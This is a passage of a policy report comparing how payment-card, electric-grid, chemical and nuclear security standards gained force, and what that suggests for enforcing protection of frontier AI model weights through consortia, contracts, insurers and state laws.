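4. If the merchant still doesn't comply, the bank can close its account. MasterCard keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped, and failure to comply with PCI DSS is one of the reasons for putting a merchant on it. Other banks check the list before they accept a new customer.

The bank has a strong incentive to supervise its merchants because it has to pay if they don't comply. In late 2006, Visa announced that it would fine banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a 2007 deadline for proving compliance.

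A breach can cost far more than these fines, because the network can also charge the acquiring bank for fraud and for replacing stolen cards. After hackers stole card data from the shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two banks about $13.3 million, which the banks collected from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa to recover the money, arguing that it had complied with the standard. A company may therefore have to pay a penalty before disputing it.

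The amount of checking depends on the size of the merchant. Visa traditionally uses these levels:

| Level | Visa transactions a year | Yearly check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment, usually by an outside assessor |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| 4 | All others | Self-assessment, with the details up to the bank |

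Many merchants also need a scan of their internet-facing systems every three months. The Council approves the outside assessors and scanning companies, but the merchant chooses and pays them. An assessor may lose a client by being too strict, though the Council can withdraw its approval if the assessor is too lenient.

A business can fail if it loses the right to handle cards. In 2005, intruders broke into CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, and exposed about 40 million card accounts. CardSystems had kept data that the networks' rules required it to delete. Visa and American Express announced that they would stop letting it process their cards, and another payments company bought it before the end of the year. No law made PCI DSS compulsory at the time, but the networks could enforce it through their contracts because CardSystems couldn't survive without them.

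### Did the card standard work?

The threat of fines seems to have pushed large merchants to comply with the standard. According to Visa, about one in eight of its largest American merchants had proved compliance in early 2006, and about three in four had by the end of 2007, after the deadlines for the new fines. Visa had also offered financial rewards for early compliance, so the fines don't account for the whole increase.

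Merchants have found it harder to stay compliant. Verizon, which sells compliance assessments, found that 55.4 per cent of the organisations it examined in 2016 met every requirement when it checked them between their yearly validations, compared with 27.9 per cent in 2019. An organisation fails this test if it misses any one of several hundred detailed requirements, so the 72 per cent that failed in 2019 didn't necessarily have bad security. But the figures show that a yearly certificate is weak evidence of a company's security six months later.

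Thieves have also stolen card data from companies with valid certificates. Heartland Payment Systems had one in 2008 while intruders were taking data on more than 100 million cards. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers. They got in with a password stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor.

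Visa's head of risk said in 2009 that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. Even if true, this is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators who check hundreds of detailed requirements after a theft will nearly always find at least one that the company failed. The claim is also commercially useful, since a company that was out of compliance is easier to charge for the damage.

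Mitch and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which some scanning tools did not consistently detect known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Merchants are the scanning companies' customers, and they are happy with a scan that misses flaws unless someone later exploits one.

### How three states wrote the standard into law

The card networks were already enforcing their rules when some states gave those rules legal force. Minnesota, Nevada and Washington each did so differently.

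Minnesota turned one of the requirements into law in 2007. It prohibited businesses from keeping the most sensitive card data, such as security codes and the full contents of the magnetic stripe, after a payment went through. A business that broke this rule and then suffered a breach had to reimburse banks for costs such as replacing cards. The law gave banks a direct claim against merchants they had no contract with.

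Since January 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS in full. A compliant business isn't liable for damages after a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted intentionally. Because the law refers to the current version, it stays up to date, but the PCI Security Standards Council, a private body owned by five companies, can change businesses' legal duties without a vote in the state legislature.

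Under a Washington State law that took effect in July 2010, large businesses and payment processors that fail to take reasonable care can owe banks the cost of replacing cards. They are exempt if the data was encrypted or if they had passed a PCI DSS assessment within the past year. A passed assessment protects a company even if its security has slipped since then.

The card networks were fining banks, and had forced CardSystems out of their payment networks, before Minnesota passed the first of the three laws. This is hard to reconcile with the RAND study, in which Mitch and colleagues write that enforcement in both payments and electricity "depends on government-authorized powers", which the AI industry lacks. They are right about electricity since 2005. The card networks did rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but AI companies can too. An AI security standard could therefore become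 binding without new legislation if a company with enough bargaining power put it in its contracts.

### Why voluntary rules failed on the power grid

Power companies had good reason to cooperate because a failure in one network can spread to its neighbours within seconds. Mitch and colleagues trace the industry's voluntary rules to a 1965 blackout that cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then set up a reliability council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its members wrote and voted on operating rules, but NERC couldn't punish companies that broke them.

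The weakness became obvious on 14 August 2003. At 3.05 p.m., the grid in northern Ohio could still have coped with any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then the power company FirstEnergy lost a high-voltage line. NERC's rules gave it 30 minutes to return the system to a safe state, but its staff neither took the necessary action nor adequately warned neighbouring companies. More lines failed, and soon after 4 p.m. the collapse spread across eight American states and Ontario.

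The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. NERC's investigators found seven violations of its rules by FirstEnergy and the regional organisations that coordinated the grid. The Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable, and blamed part of the problem on how the industry made its rules:

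- Some rules were too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and NERC had been slow to fix ones that it knew were unclear.
- The quality of audits varied greatly between regions.
- A company that failed an audit had no obligation to fix the problem.
- NERC's budget of $13 million a year ultimately came from the companies it was supposed to oversee.

The Task Force said weak standards reflected "at least as much on the industry community" as on NERC, because members drafted and voted on them. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar structure, since its money and its board both come from its members.

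Some regions had tried to enforce reliability standards without a law. In the West, many companies signed power purchase contracts that required both sides to follow the standards. In the Northeast, companies that fell short faced increasing scrutiny from their peers and the public. The Task Force thought both methods had helped, but it still made compulsory standards with penalties its first recommendation. No power company was in Visa's position of having a contract that almost everyone in payments needed and its own reason to enforce it.

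### What Congress changed in 2005

Draft bills had proposed compulsory standards since 1998, and NERC itself wanted legal powers. Congress passed the proposals in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The blackout helped get them passed, but so did the existing drafts, because legislators didn't have to invent a system in the months after the blackout.

The law lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, including cybersecurity standards. The organisation must be independent of the companies it oversees, give interested parties fair representation, and allow public comment. FERC certified NERC in 2006. NERC is not a government agency. It resembles a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government regulator.

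Industry experts draft each standard. Utilities, large customers and other groups then vote in separate segments, so that one type of company can't win through numbers alone, and a standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote. After NERC's board approves it, the standard goes to FERC, which has three main powers:

- It can approve a standard that it finds fair and in the public interest, which makes compliance compulsory.
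- It can reject a standard and send it back to NERC with its objections.
- It can order NERC to write or change a standard on a particular subject.

The law doesn't let FERC write the standard itself. FERC must give weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC about a standard's effect on competition. Congress evidently expected that companies might use reliability rules to disadvantage their rivals. Critics of the AI developers have a similar fear about shared security practices.

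### The first compulsory cybersecurity standards

NERC's security standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP). Work on them began with a formal request in May 2003, three months before the blackout, while the industry followed a temporary voluntary standard. Most of the dates in the table come from a presentation by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2008).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
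| May 2003 | Formal request for a standard |
| June 2004 | Drafting starts |
| March 2006 | The industry votes in favour |
| August 2006 | NERC submits eight standards to FERC |
| January 2008 | FERC approves them and orders changes |
| April 2008 | The standards take legal effect |
| Mid-2009 | Earliest date for full, auditable compliance |
| July 2016 | A thoroughly revised version takes effect |

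FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Order 706, 2008) shows how a regulator can strengthen industry-written standards. The eight standards required companies to identify their critical equipment, protect it behind electronic and physical barriers, check the backgrounds of people with access, and prepare for attacks. But NERC had told companies to interpret the standards "using reasonable business judgment".

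That phrase has a particular meaning in American company law, where courts rarely second-guess a director's honest business decision. In its guidance, NERC advised reviewers to replace a company's judgement with their own only in extreme circumstances. FERC objected that an attack on one company could affect the whole grid, so a company couldn't use its own business interests to decide how far to comply. Some power companies replied that they needed flexibility, or that the phrase made clear that cost was relevant, but NERC and many others agreed to remove it.

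FERC also ordered NERC to remove a clause that let companies accept a risk instead of dealing with it, and to set conditions for claiming that a measure was technically infeasible. The Forum's 2024 brief has a similar caveat that its practices may not suit every firm or situation. The caveat is reasonable in voluntary advice, but a regulator or customer who wanted to enforce the brief would have to decide who judges whether a practice is suitable.

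FERC approved the eight standards while ordering the changes. If it had sent them back, the country would have had no mandatory cybersecurity rules for the grid while the industry redrafted the standards. NIST had similarly recommended using the industry's text temporarily and moving to NIST's stricter framework within two or three years.

The changes took much longer. FERC eventually set a deadline of 31 March 2013 for standards that fully met its 2008 order, and the revised version took effect in July 2016, 13 years after the first request. That is longer than large language models have existed. An AI standard that took this long would cover equipment and attacks that no longer mattered much. Approving a first version quickly would help only if revisions were also faster.

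### How NERC checks and punishes

Regional organisations do most of the monitoring on NERC's behalf. They rely on companies to report their own violations, but they also carry out scheduled audits and spot checks, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *NERC’s enforcement power* (2019). When the rules became compulsory, the maximum penalty was $1 million a day for each violation, and it has since risen with inflation.

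The regional organisation usually negotiates a settlement that includes repairs. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, and it can take effect 31 days later. FERC can review the penalty and confirm, change or cancel it. The company can also request a review, which gives it some protection against overzealous enforcement.

In January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million settlement with a utility over 127 violations. The previous record for security violations was $2.7 million, according to Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems*. GlobalSpec's *Utility hit with record fine for cybersecurity violations* reported that NERC rated 13 of the violations as serious, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. The violations included poor vetting of software updates and badly configured firewalls. Reed Smith's lawyers noted that a large number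 of violations can itself create a serious risk, even if many are minor.

The penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation, which a large utility can easily afford. The case also suggests that this company didn't take the standards seriously even after they had been mandatory for many years. E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine* quotes a former regulator who called the company's approach "ad hoc, informal, inconsistent, chaotic" and blamed its culture.

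Most penalties are far smaller. NERC (2020) published a settlement of $225,000. In another case (NERC, 2019), a company paid nothing after auditors found that it had spent two years in violation of the rule on identifying its critical systems. Mitch and colleagues found that most of the systems they studied punish sparingly and try to get companies to fix problems. If every admission led to a large fine, companies would probably report fewer of their own mistakes.

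Audits can improve security before they begin. In an April 2019 case, NERC recorded ten violations that a company had discovered and reported while preparing for an audit. The company might have found them anyway, but the audit gave it a deadline. The Forum could create a similar incentive by arranging outside audits, even if it kept the results private.

Outsiders have limited means to judge how well the system works. NERC withheld the name of the utility it fined in 2019, and the same year it objected when someone asked FERC to release the full penalty notices, arguing that they contained information that could endanger the companies' security. It made an exception for a company that it no longer supervised and whose facilities had changed hands. In 2020, NERC and FERC stopped publishing notices about security violations. Secrecy helps hide companies' weaknesses from attackers, but it also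 spares the companies embarrassment, which can be a useful penalty.

### What the electricity standards missed

Under the first version of the standards, each company decided which of its assets were critical, and most of the other rules applied only to the computer systems behind those assets. A company that identified no critical assets had very little to do. In April 2009, NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 31 per cent of the companies that answered a survey had identified even one critical asset. Some small companies may not have had any, but he asked the others to look again. The revised standards replaced much of this discretion with fixed criteria.

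An AI standard could easily have the same problem. If developers decided for themselves which models were valuable enough to need strong protection, they could set the threshold just above their current models and avoid the cost. An outside body would have to set the threshold or at least check it.

The 2005 law also excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage networks that bring electricity to homes. It covers companies that own, run or use the main grid, but not their suppliers. In 2007, most of the power companies and industry groups that commented on suppliers told FERC that it had no authority over them. Utilities had to put security requirements in their contracts instead, and NERC's standard on managing supplier risks did not take effect until 2020. Frontier developers also depend heavily on suppliers, as the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor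 showed.

Even where the standards applied, they didn't fully cover the practices NIST recommended, according to a 2019 Government Accountability Office review cited by Mitch and colleagues. Companies may also focus on passing audits. One expert told the RAND team that companies under rigid rules can start ticking boxes and assume that this makes them secure.

### What the RAND comparison adds

Mitch and colleagues compared the rules in payments and electricity with those for health records, defence contractors, cloud services, chemicals and nuclear power. They identified four elements a system of security rules needs: an organisation with enough authority and expertise to lead it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. If one is weak, they argue, companies comply less and leave more gaps in their security.

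The histories of payments and electricity fit this framework well. Before 2005, NERC had leadership and requirements, but it verified compliance inconsistently and could not enforce the requirements. The card networks had strong enforcement from the start but recurring problems with the quality of their assessments. The Frontier Model Forum has some leadership and a short list of recommendations, but no verification or enforcement.

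The strongest evidence in the RAND study is about verification. The US Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019 its inspector general audited some of them and found that they weren't consistently applying the required controls. Some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Health regulators also found widespread failures when they began auditing hospitals and insurers that had been assessing themselves. Frontier developers have better engineers than most of these organisations but face much more dangerous attackers, so there is little reason to rely on their word alone.

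Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that too little public data exists to tell which system leads to the best security. They can show that audits and penalties make companies comply with a standard, but not that compliance would stop a state attacker, which the card standard was never meant to do.

### Who could enforce a standard for frontier AI?

The card networks could make their standard binding because they controlled something merchants needed, had their own reasons to prevent theft, and could usually tell when a theft had happened. Cloud providers, chip makers and large customers each have some of these advantages in AI.

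Cloud providers have the most obvious leverage, since a developer can't train or run a frontier model without enormous computing power. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could require developers that rent its machines to accept outside security tests and a cap on outgoing data, and it could enforce the cap itself because the data leaves through its network. In the earlier example of companies A and B, a penalty of more than $20 million was enough to keep both to their security pledge. Losing access to computing power would cost a frontier developer much more.

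But a cloud provider has less reason to use this power than Visa had. It doesn't normally bear the losses when someone steals a customer's weights, and it would lose a great deal of money if a strict rule drove a frontier developer to a rival. Visa ran much less risk of losing business, because a shop that stopped taking Visa would turn away many of its own customers. Google trains its models on its own machines, and Amazon and Microsoft train models too, so all three would have to enforce the standard on themselves. If they agreed to refuse service to developers that didn't comply, they would take on the antitrust risk that the card networks reduce by enforcing separately.

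Chip makers have less continuous control. NVIDIA could refuse to sell its next generation of chips to a developer with poor security, but it can't easily take back chips it has already sold. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. NVIDIA also has reasons not to refuse sales, because it earns money from selling more chips and supports open weights.

Large customers can put security requirements in their purchasing contracts, and many already ask software suppliers for independent audits. A bank that uses an AI model mainly wants to protect its own data and keep the service running. It might not lose anything if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights, so it has little reason to pay more for SL4 security. A government has a much stronger interest in preventing such theft. Mitch and colleagues outline a programme in which developers would need security approval to sell to American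 federal agencies, with protection equivalent to SL5 for models that handle secret information. The programme would cover only developers that wanted the government's business enough to accept the cost.

Theft of model weights is also harder to notice than card fraud or a blackout. Banks can trace stolen cards to a shop by finding where the victims all used them, and nobody could have hidden the 2003 blackout. A state that stole weights would try to use them secretly, so the theft might never lead to a penalty or create public pressure for a law. An AI standard would therefore have to depend more on inspections before a theft than on punishment afterwards.

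The table compares the conditions that made the two standards binding with the situation in frontier AI. It omits the new state AI laws.

| | Payment cards | Electricity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules? | Card networks, mainly for merchants, banks and processors | Industry experts, with a vote by the industry | Consortium members, for themselves or for companies that use AI |
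| What led to binding rules? | Card theft and the burden of several separate programmes | The blackout of August 2003, with draft legislation ready | No comparable event so far, and a theft could stay secret |
| Who could punish? | Each card network, through the banks | NERC and FERC | None of the consortia; cloud providers could do so through contracts |
| What could a company lose? | Money, and ultimately the ability to take cards | Up to $1 million a day per violation at first | Access to computing power, if a cloud provider made security a condition |
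| Who checked? | Approved assessors for the largest merchants; most others assessed themselves | Regional auditors, who also relied on self-reports | Testers that each developer chooses; no consortium inspects its members |
| Could a company opt out? | Only by giving up card payments | Not if it ran part of the main grid | Yes |
| How long did it take? | About five years from Visa's first programme to the common standard | About five years from the first request to legal force | RAND published its security levels in 2024, and no consortium has adopted them |

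## How well do voluntary industry norms work when nobody enforces them?

The payment and electricity standards gained force when somebody could punish companies for ignoring them. Other industries have relied on shared advice, peer pressure and concern for reputation instead of penalties, as the AI consortia do now. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme that the American chemical industry started in 1989.

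### Responsible Care without outside checks

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body with about 180 member companies, responded by making Responsible Care a condition of membership.

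The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste and let each company decide how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and nobody outside had to verify it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

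Scholars disagreed about whether a voluntary programme without penalties could work. Some expected companies to join for the reputation and then avoid the effort, especially because membership made good and bad performers look alike. Others thought new values, the exchange of useful techniques and embarrassment in front of fellow executives would improve companies' behaviour.

King and Lenox could test these predictions because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and checked whether each company did better or worse than that.

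Large companies, well-known companies, and those that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, but that test relied only on companies that joined late or left early, and most members had belonged from the start. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed their improvement.

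Companies outside Responsible Care improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Without that comparison, the programme would have looked like a success, because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public pressure onto non-members.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached the harsher conclusion that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across all the plants, so this was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It used instrumental variables, a statistical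 method that tries to separate the effect of joining from differences between the companies that join and those that do not.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic count a separate study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran among those that found an improvement in participants' performance. This is possibly because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most pollution harms other people. Companies may follow good advice when they would bear much of the loss themselves. Theft of model weights falls between the two, since it hurts the developer but may hurt the public much more.

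### What changed when the industry added outside certification

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to such criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In 2005, Responsible Care began to require independent certification of all participants.

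*Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), from the trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, says that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figure for similar companies outside the programme, so the reduction doesn't show whether certification helped. Emissions fell much more in the 1990s, by nearly half, and Responsible Care apparently deserved little credit for that.

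According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later concluded that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. Certification supplies only the impartial checks, and how much they reveal depends on what the auditor has to check. If a company chooses its own targets, an auditor can confirm that it has them and follows its procedures, but the certificate reveals little about how much the company pollutes. Similarly, an auditor could certify that a frontier developer followed the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief without finding out whether a state attacker could steal its model weights.

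### Why the nuclear industry's private system had force

In 1979, after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, American reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law required them to. They helped write its performance criteria, committed to meeting them, and gave it authority to press individual members for change, according to a report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

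INPO inspects plants with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other operators. Wallace's presentation on INPO describes the reviews as intrusive, comprehensive and based on performance. INPO keeps the results confidential but gives numerical grades, so a chief executive can't easily mistake a poor result for an acceptable one. It briefs chief executives directly, and its board consists of chief executives and other senior executives.

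INPO's members also face financial pressure. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive, listed insurance rates among the ways it holds members accountable, along with tough language, follow-up and pressure from the rest of the industry. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points out that American reactor owners in effect insure each other, because the Price-Anderson Act requires them all to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers. A careless operator can therefore cost all the others money, which gives operators a reason to inspect each other properly.

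The NRC can also order a plant to shut down. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one of these cases the NRC inspected the plant and closed it.

People who admire INPO disagree about how much of its success it owes to the regulator. Devanney credits INPO's inspectors, who know how to run a reactor and where to look for trouble, and has little respect for the NRC's inspectors. King and Lenox think INPO may have succeeded because sanctions backed it. Both could be right, since skilled inspectors find problems and the threat of closure gets them fixed. The two effects are hard to separate because all American reactor operators belong to INPO and answer to the NRC, so there is no comparison group like the one for Responsible Care. Rees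 judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but his evidence is a case study.

The table compares the two programmes with the Frontier Model Forum.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies | 27 in the NRC's report | Six |
| Who checks them? | Each company checks itself | Visiting teams with staff from other operators | No checks by the Forum |
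| What does a poor performer risk? | Embarrassment | A low grade, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | No penalty from the Forum |
| Who governs it? | Chemical executives | Chief executives and senior executives | Mostly policy and governance staff |

The Forum is small enough for peer pressure to work. But its members compete intensely, whereas government regulation limited competition between electric utilities. An AI developer would take a bigger commercial risk than a reactor owner by letting rivals inspect its defences. AI developers also have no shared insurance that would make each of them pay for thefts from the others.

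After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a White House commission considered a body like INPO for the oil industry. Its co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO's record is therefore much better evidence for private inspection alongside a regulator than for private inspection alone.

### How companies scored on their White House commitments

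Nobody can repeat King and Lenox's study for AI security, because there is no public register of attempted or successful thefts of model weights. Researchers have instead compared what companies promised with what they disclosed.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up with the White House, including one to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

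The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but that explains at most 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups. The Forum did not necessarily cause the rest of the difference, since its members are also among the largest developers and all six signed in the first round.

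Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results, because they give the data company Palantir no points in one place and full marks in the other. The Forum's members averaged 44 per cent, also their lowest score for any commitment. The table shows where the researchers found enough public evidence to award a point.

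| | Secure storage of weights | Programme to detect insider threats | Access only for staff who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |

### Failure to act or failure to disclose?

A company marked "no" in this table may still have had the protection. Anthropic got no point for limiting access because its policy described tools for managing access without saying that they restricted access to the weights. But it had also described joint approval as a way of protecting weights, so this looks more like a gap in the policy document than in the defences. Amazon got no point for detecting insider threats because the researchers found nothing specific to its Nova models, though a company-wide programme may have covered them.

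Some low scores also matter less than others. Several of the 16 companies build few models of their own, and Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking companies with such different businesses to make the same commitments.

A "yes" may instead overstate compliance, because the researchers relied on companies' own statements. The defence contractors that certified their own cybersecurity would have scored well on such a test until auditors checked their claims.

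Companies have a legitimate reason to keep their security details private, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, they hadn't promised the White House that they would publish evidence. But at least one company met each of the three criteria on weights. If OpenAI and Microsoft can disclose that they restrict access, others can probably do so without helping a thief. Companies could tell an independent auditor, rather than the public, who has access and how the checks work.

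### Newer scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies that 12 companies published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies that had made the promise, including Mistral and MiniMax, published nothing. The paper used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a demanding standard for a young field. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent.

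On measures against theft, Amazon scored 74 per cent, Microsoft 49, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 each, Meta 10, and xAI zero. Amazon had met only one of Wang and colleagues' three criteria, but it devoted nearly three pages of its policy to security and named particular encryption standards. xAI claimed "appropriate information security standards" in its policy without describing any. The scores measure how much a company commits to on paper, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that only independent audits could distinguish poor security from poor documentation. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned any process for outsiders to verify that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25 per cent for it.

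The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the most recent broad assessment, doesn't score weight security, on the grounds that companies rarely disclose enough about it. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on other safety practices, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the grades partly reflect the institute's views.

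Its more important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. These pledges weren't about securing model weights, but a company that adopts strong security alone faces similar pressure to retreat, and outsiders would be less likely to notice if it did.

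### Why one weak developer matters

An average security score across developers can hide the one a thief is most likely to target. Suppose six developers have equally capable models, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all six developers avoid theft is 0.99^6, or about 94 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 6 per cent.

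Now suppose one developer neglects its security and its risk rises to 20 per cent. The chance that no developer loses its weights falls to 0.99⁵ × 0.80, or about 76 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 24 per cent.

| Yearly risk at each developer | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| All six at 1% | 6% |
| Five at 1%, one at 20% | 24% |
| Five at 0.5%, one at 20% | 22% |
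| Five at 1%, one at 10% | 14% |

Total risk would fall by only about 2 percentage points if the five careful developers halved their risk, but by more than 9 if the careless one did. A consortium that makes its strongest members stronger may therefore do little for the public if it leaves out the weakest developer.

Real thefts wouldn't be independent, because a flaw in software that all six developers use could lead several to lose their weights in the same year. But the comparison doesn't depend much on independence. If one developer has a 20 per cent chance of theft and the other five have a 1 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one theft is between 20 and 25 per cent, however the risks are connected. If all six have a 1 per cent chance, it is at most 6 per cent.

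The assumption that the models are equally capable matters more. A thief who wants the best model may have no use for the weights of a developer that is a year behind. But a state attacker that fails at five well-defended companies may put more effort into the sixth, raising that company's risk further.

This makes it hard to decide whom a voluntary body should admit. Responsible Care took in heavy polluters without making them improve, and membership may have helped hide their performance. The Frontier Model Forum has the companies that score best on the White House commitments, but if it required strong protection for weights, the developer that scored 20 per cent could stay out. INPO could make demands without losing its weakest members because a reactor owner that left would have struggled to get insurance and would still have faced the NRC.

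## Do the consortia's documents already work as de facto standards?

The consortia's documents mostly don't work as de facto standards for protecting model weights. Three American states now require large frontier developers to explain how they use industry best practices, but none of their laws names a consortium. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives RAND's 2024 report, not a consortium document, as its example of relevant security guidance. Still, the consortia's documents could gain force quickly, because under the California and New York laws, a developer that promises in its published safety framework to follow one of these documents risks a fine if it breaks the promise.

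### How advice turns into an obligation

The table lists seven ways in which a voluntary text can gain force.

| Route | How the text gains force | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that refer to industry practice | Companies have to explain how they use it | Three state laws refer to best practices but name no consortium |
| Regulators' guidance | A regulator cites the text | The EU code cites RAND; a British code cites individual companies |
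| Negligence suits | A court treats the text as evidence of reasonable care | No well-known case about stolen weights |
| Insurance | An insurer asks about the practice before giving cover | No well-known example |
| Government purchasing | An agency makes the practice a condition of sale | CoSAI could get there through OASIS |
| Customer contracts | A buyer demands proof | Buyers ask for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates |
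| Audits | An auditor measures the company against the text | Compulsory audits start in Illinois in 2028 |

An American court could consider the Forum's 2024 brief in a negligence case, but it wouldn't have to accept that following the brief was enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), barges sank in a storm because the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tug companies did not generally provide radios, but the appeals court held the company liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. On that reasoning, a developer that followed the entire brief could still lose if a cap on outgoing data would have prevented a theft at reasonable cost. Few victims would get a court to rule on a developer's precautions, though. A hospital attacked with a stolen model, for example, would first have to find out that the model was stolen, and then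 show that the attack would have failed without it.

Insurers can set their own conditions without waiting for a lawsuit. Applicants for cyber insurance usually answer questions about their security, and they can lose their cover if an answer is wrong. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a customer's policy, alleging that the customer had falsely claimed to use multi-factor authentication. An insurer could also ask a developer about joint approval for access to weights, but the question would have to be more precise than the Forum's brief.

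Business customers tend to ask for standards that a company can be audited against. The Frontier Model Forum points developers to two of these, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and recommends independent audits even where nobody requires them. This advice probably promotes those standards more than it promotes the brief. But in a SOC 2 audit, the company largely designs its own controls and the auditor checks whether they meet general criteria, so a good report doesn't show that the model weights are safe from a state attacker.

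Regulators already draw on industry security advice. The voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* cites 2023 documents by Google and NVIDIA alongside NIST and ISO 27001 in its advice on managing threats. The UK government planned to use its code to help develop a global standard. CoSAI didn't exist in 2023, but its later papers could take the same path from industry advice to government guidance to international standard.

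### What California, New York and Illinois require

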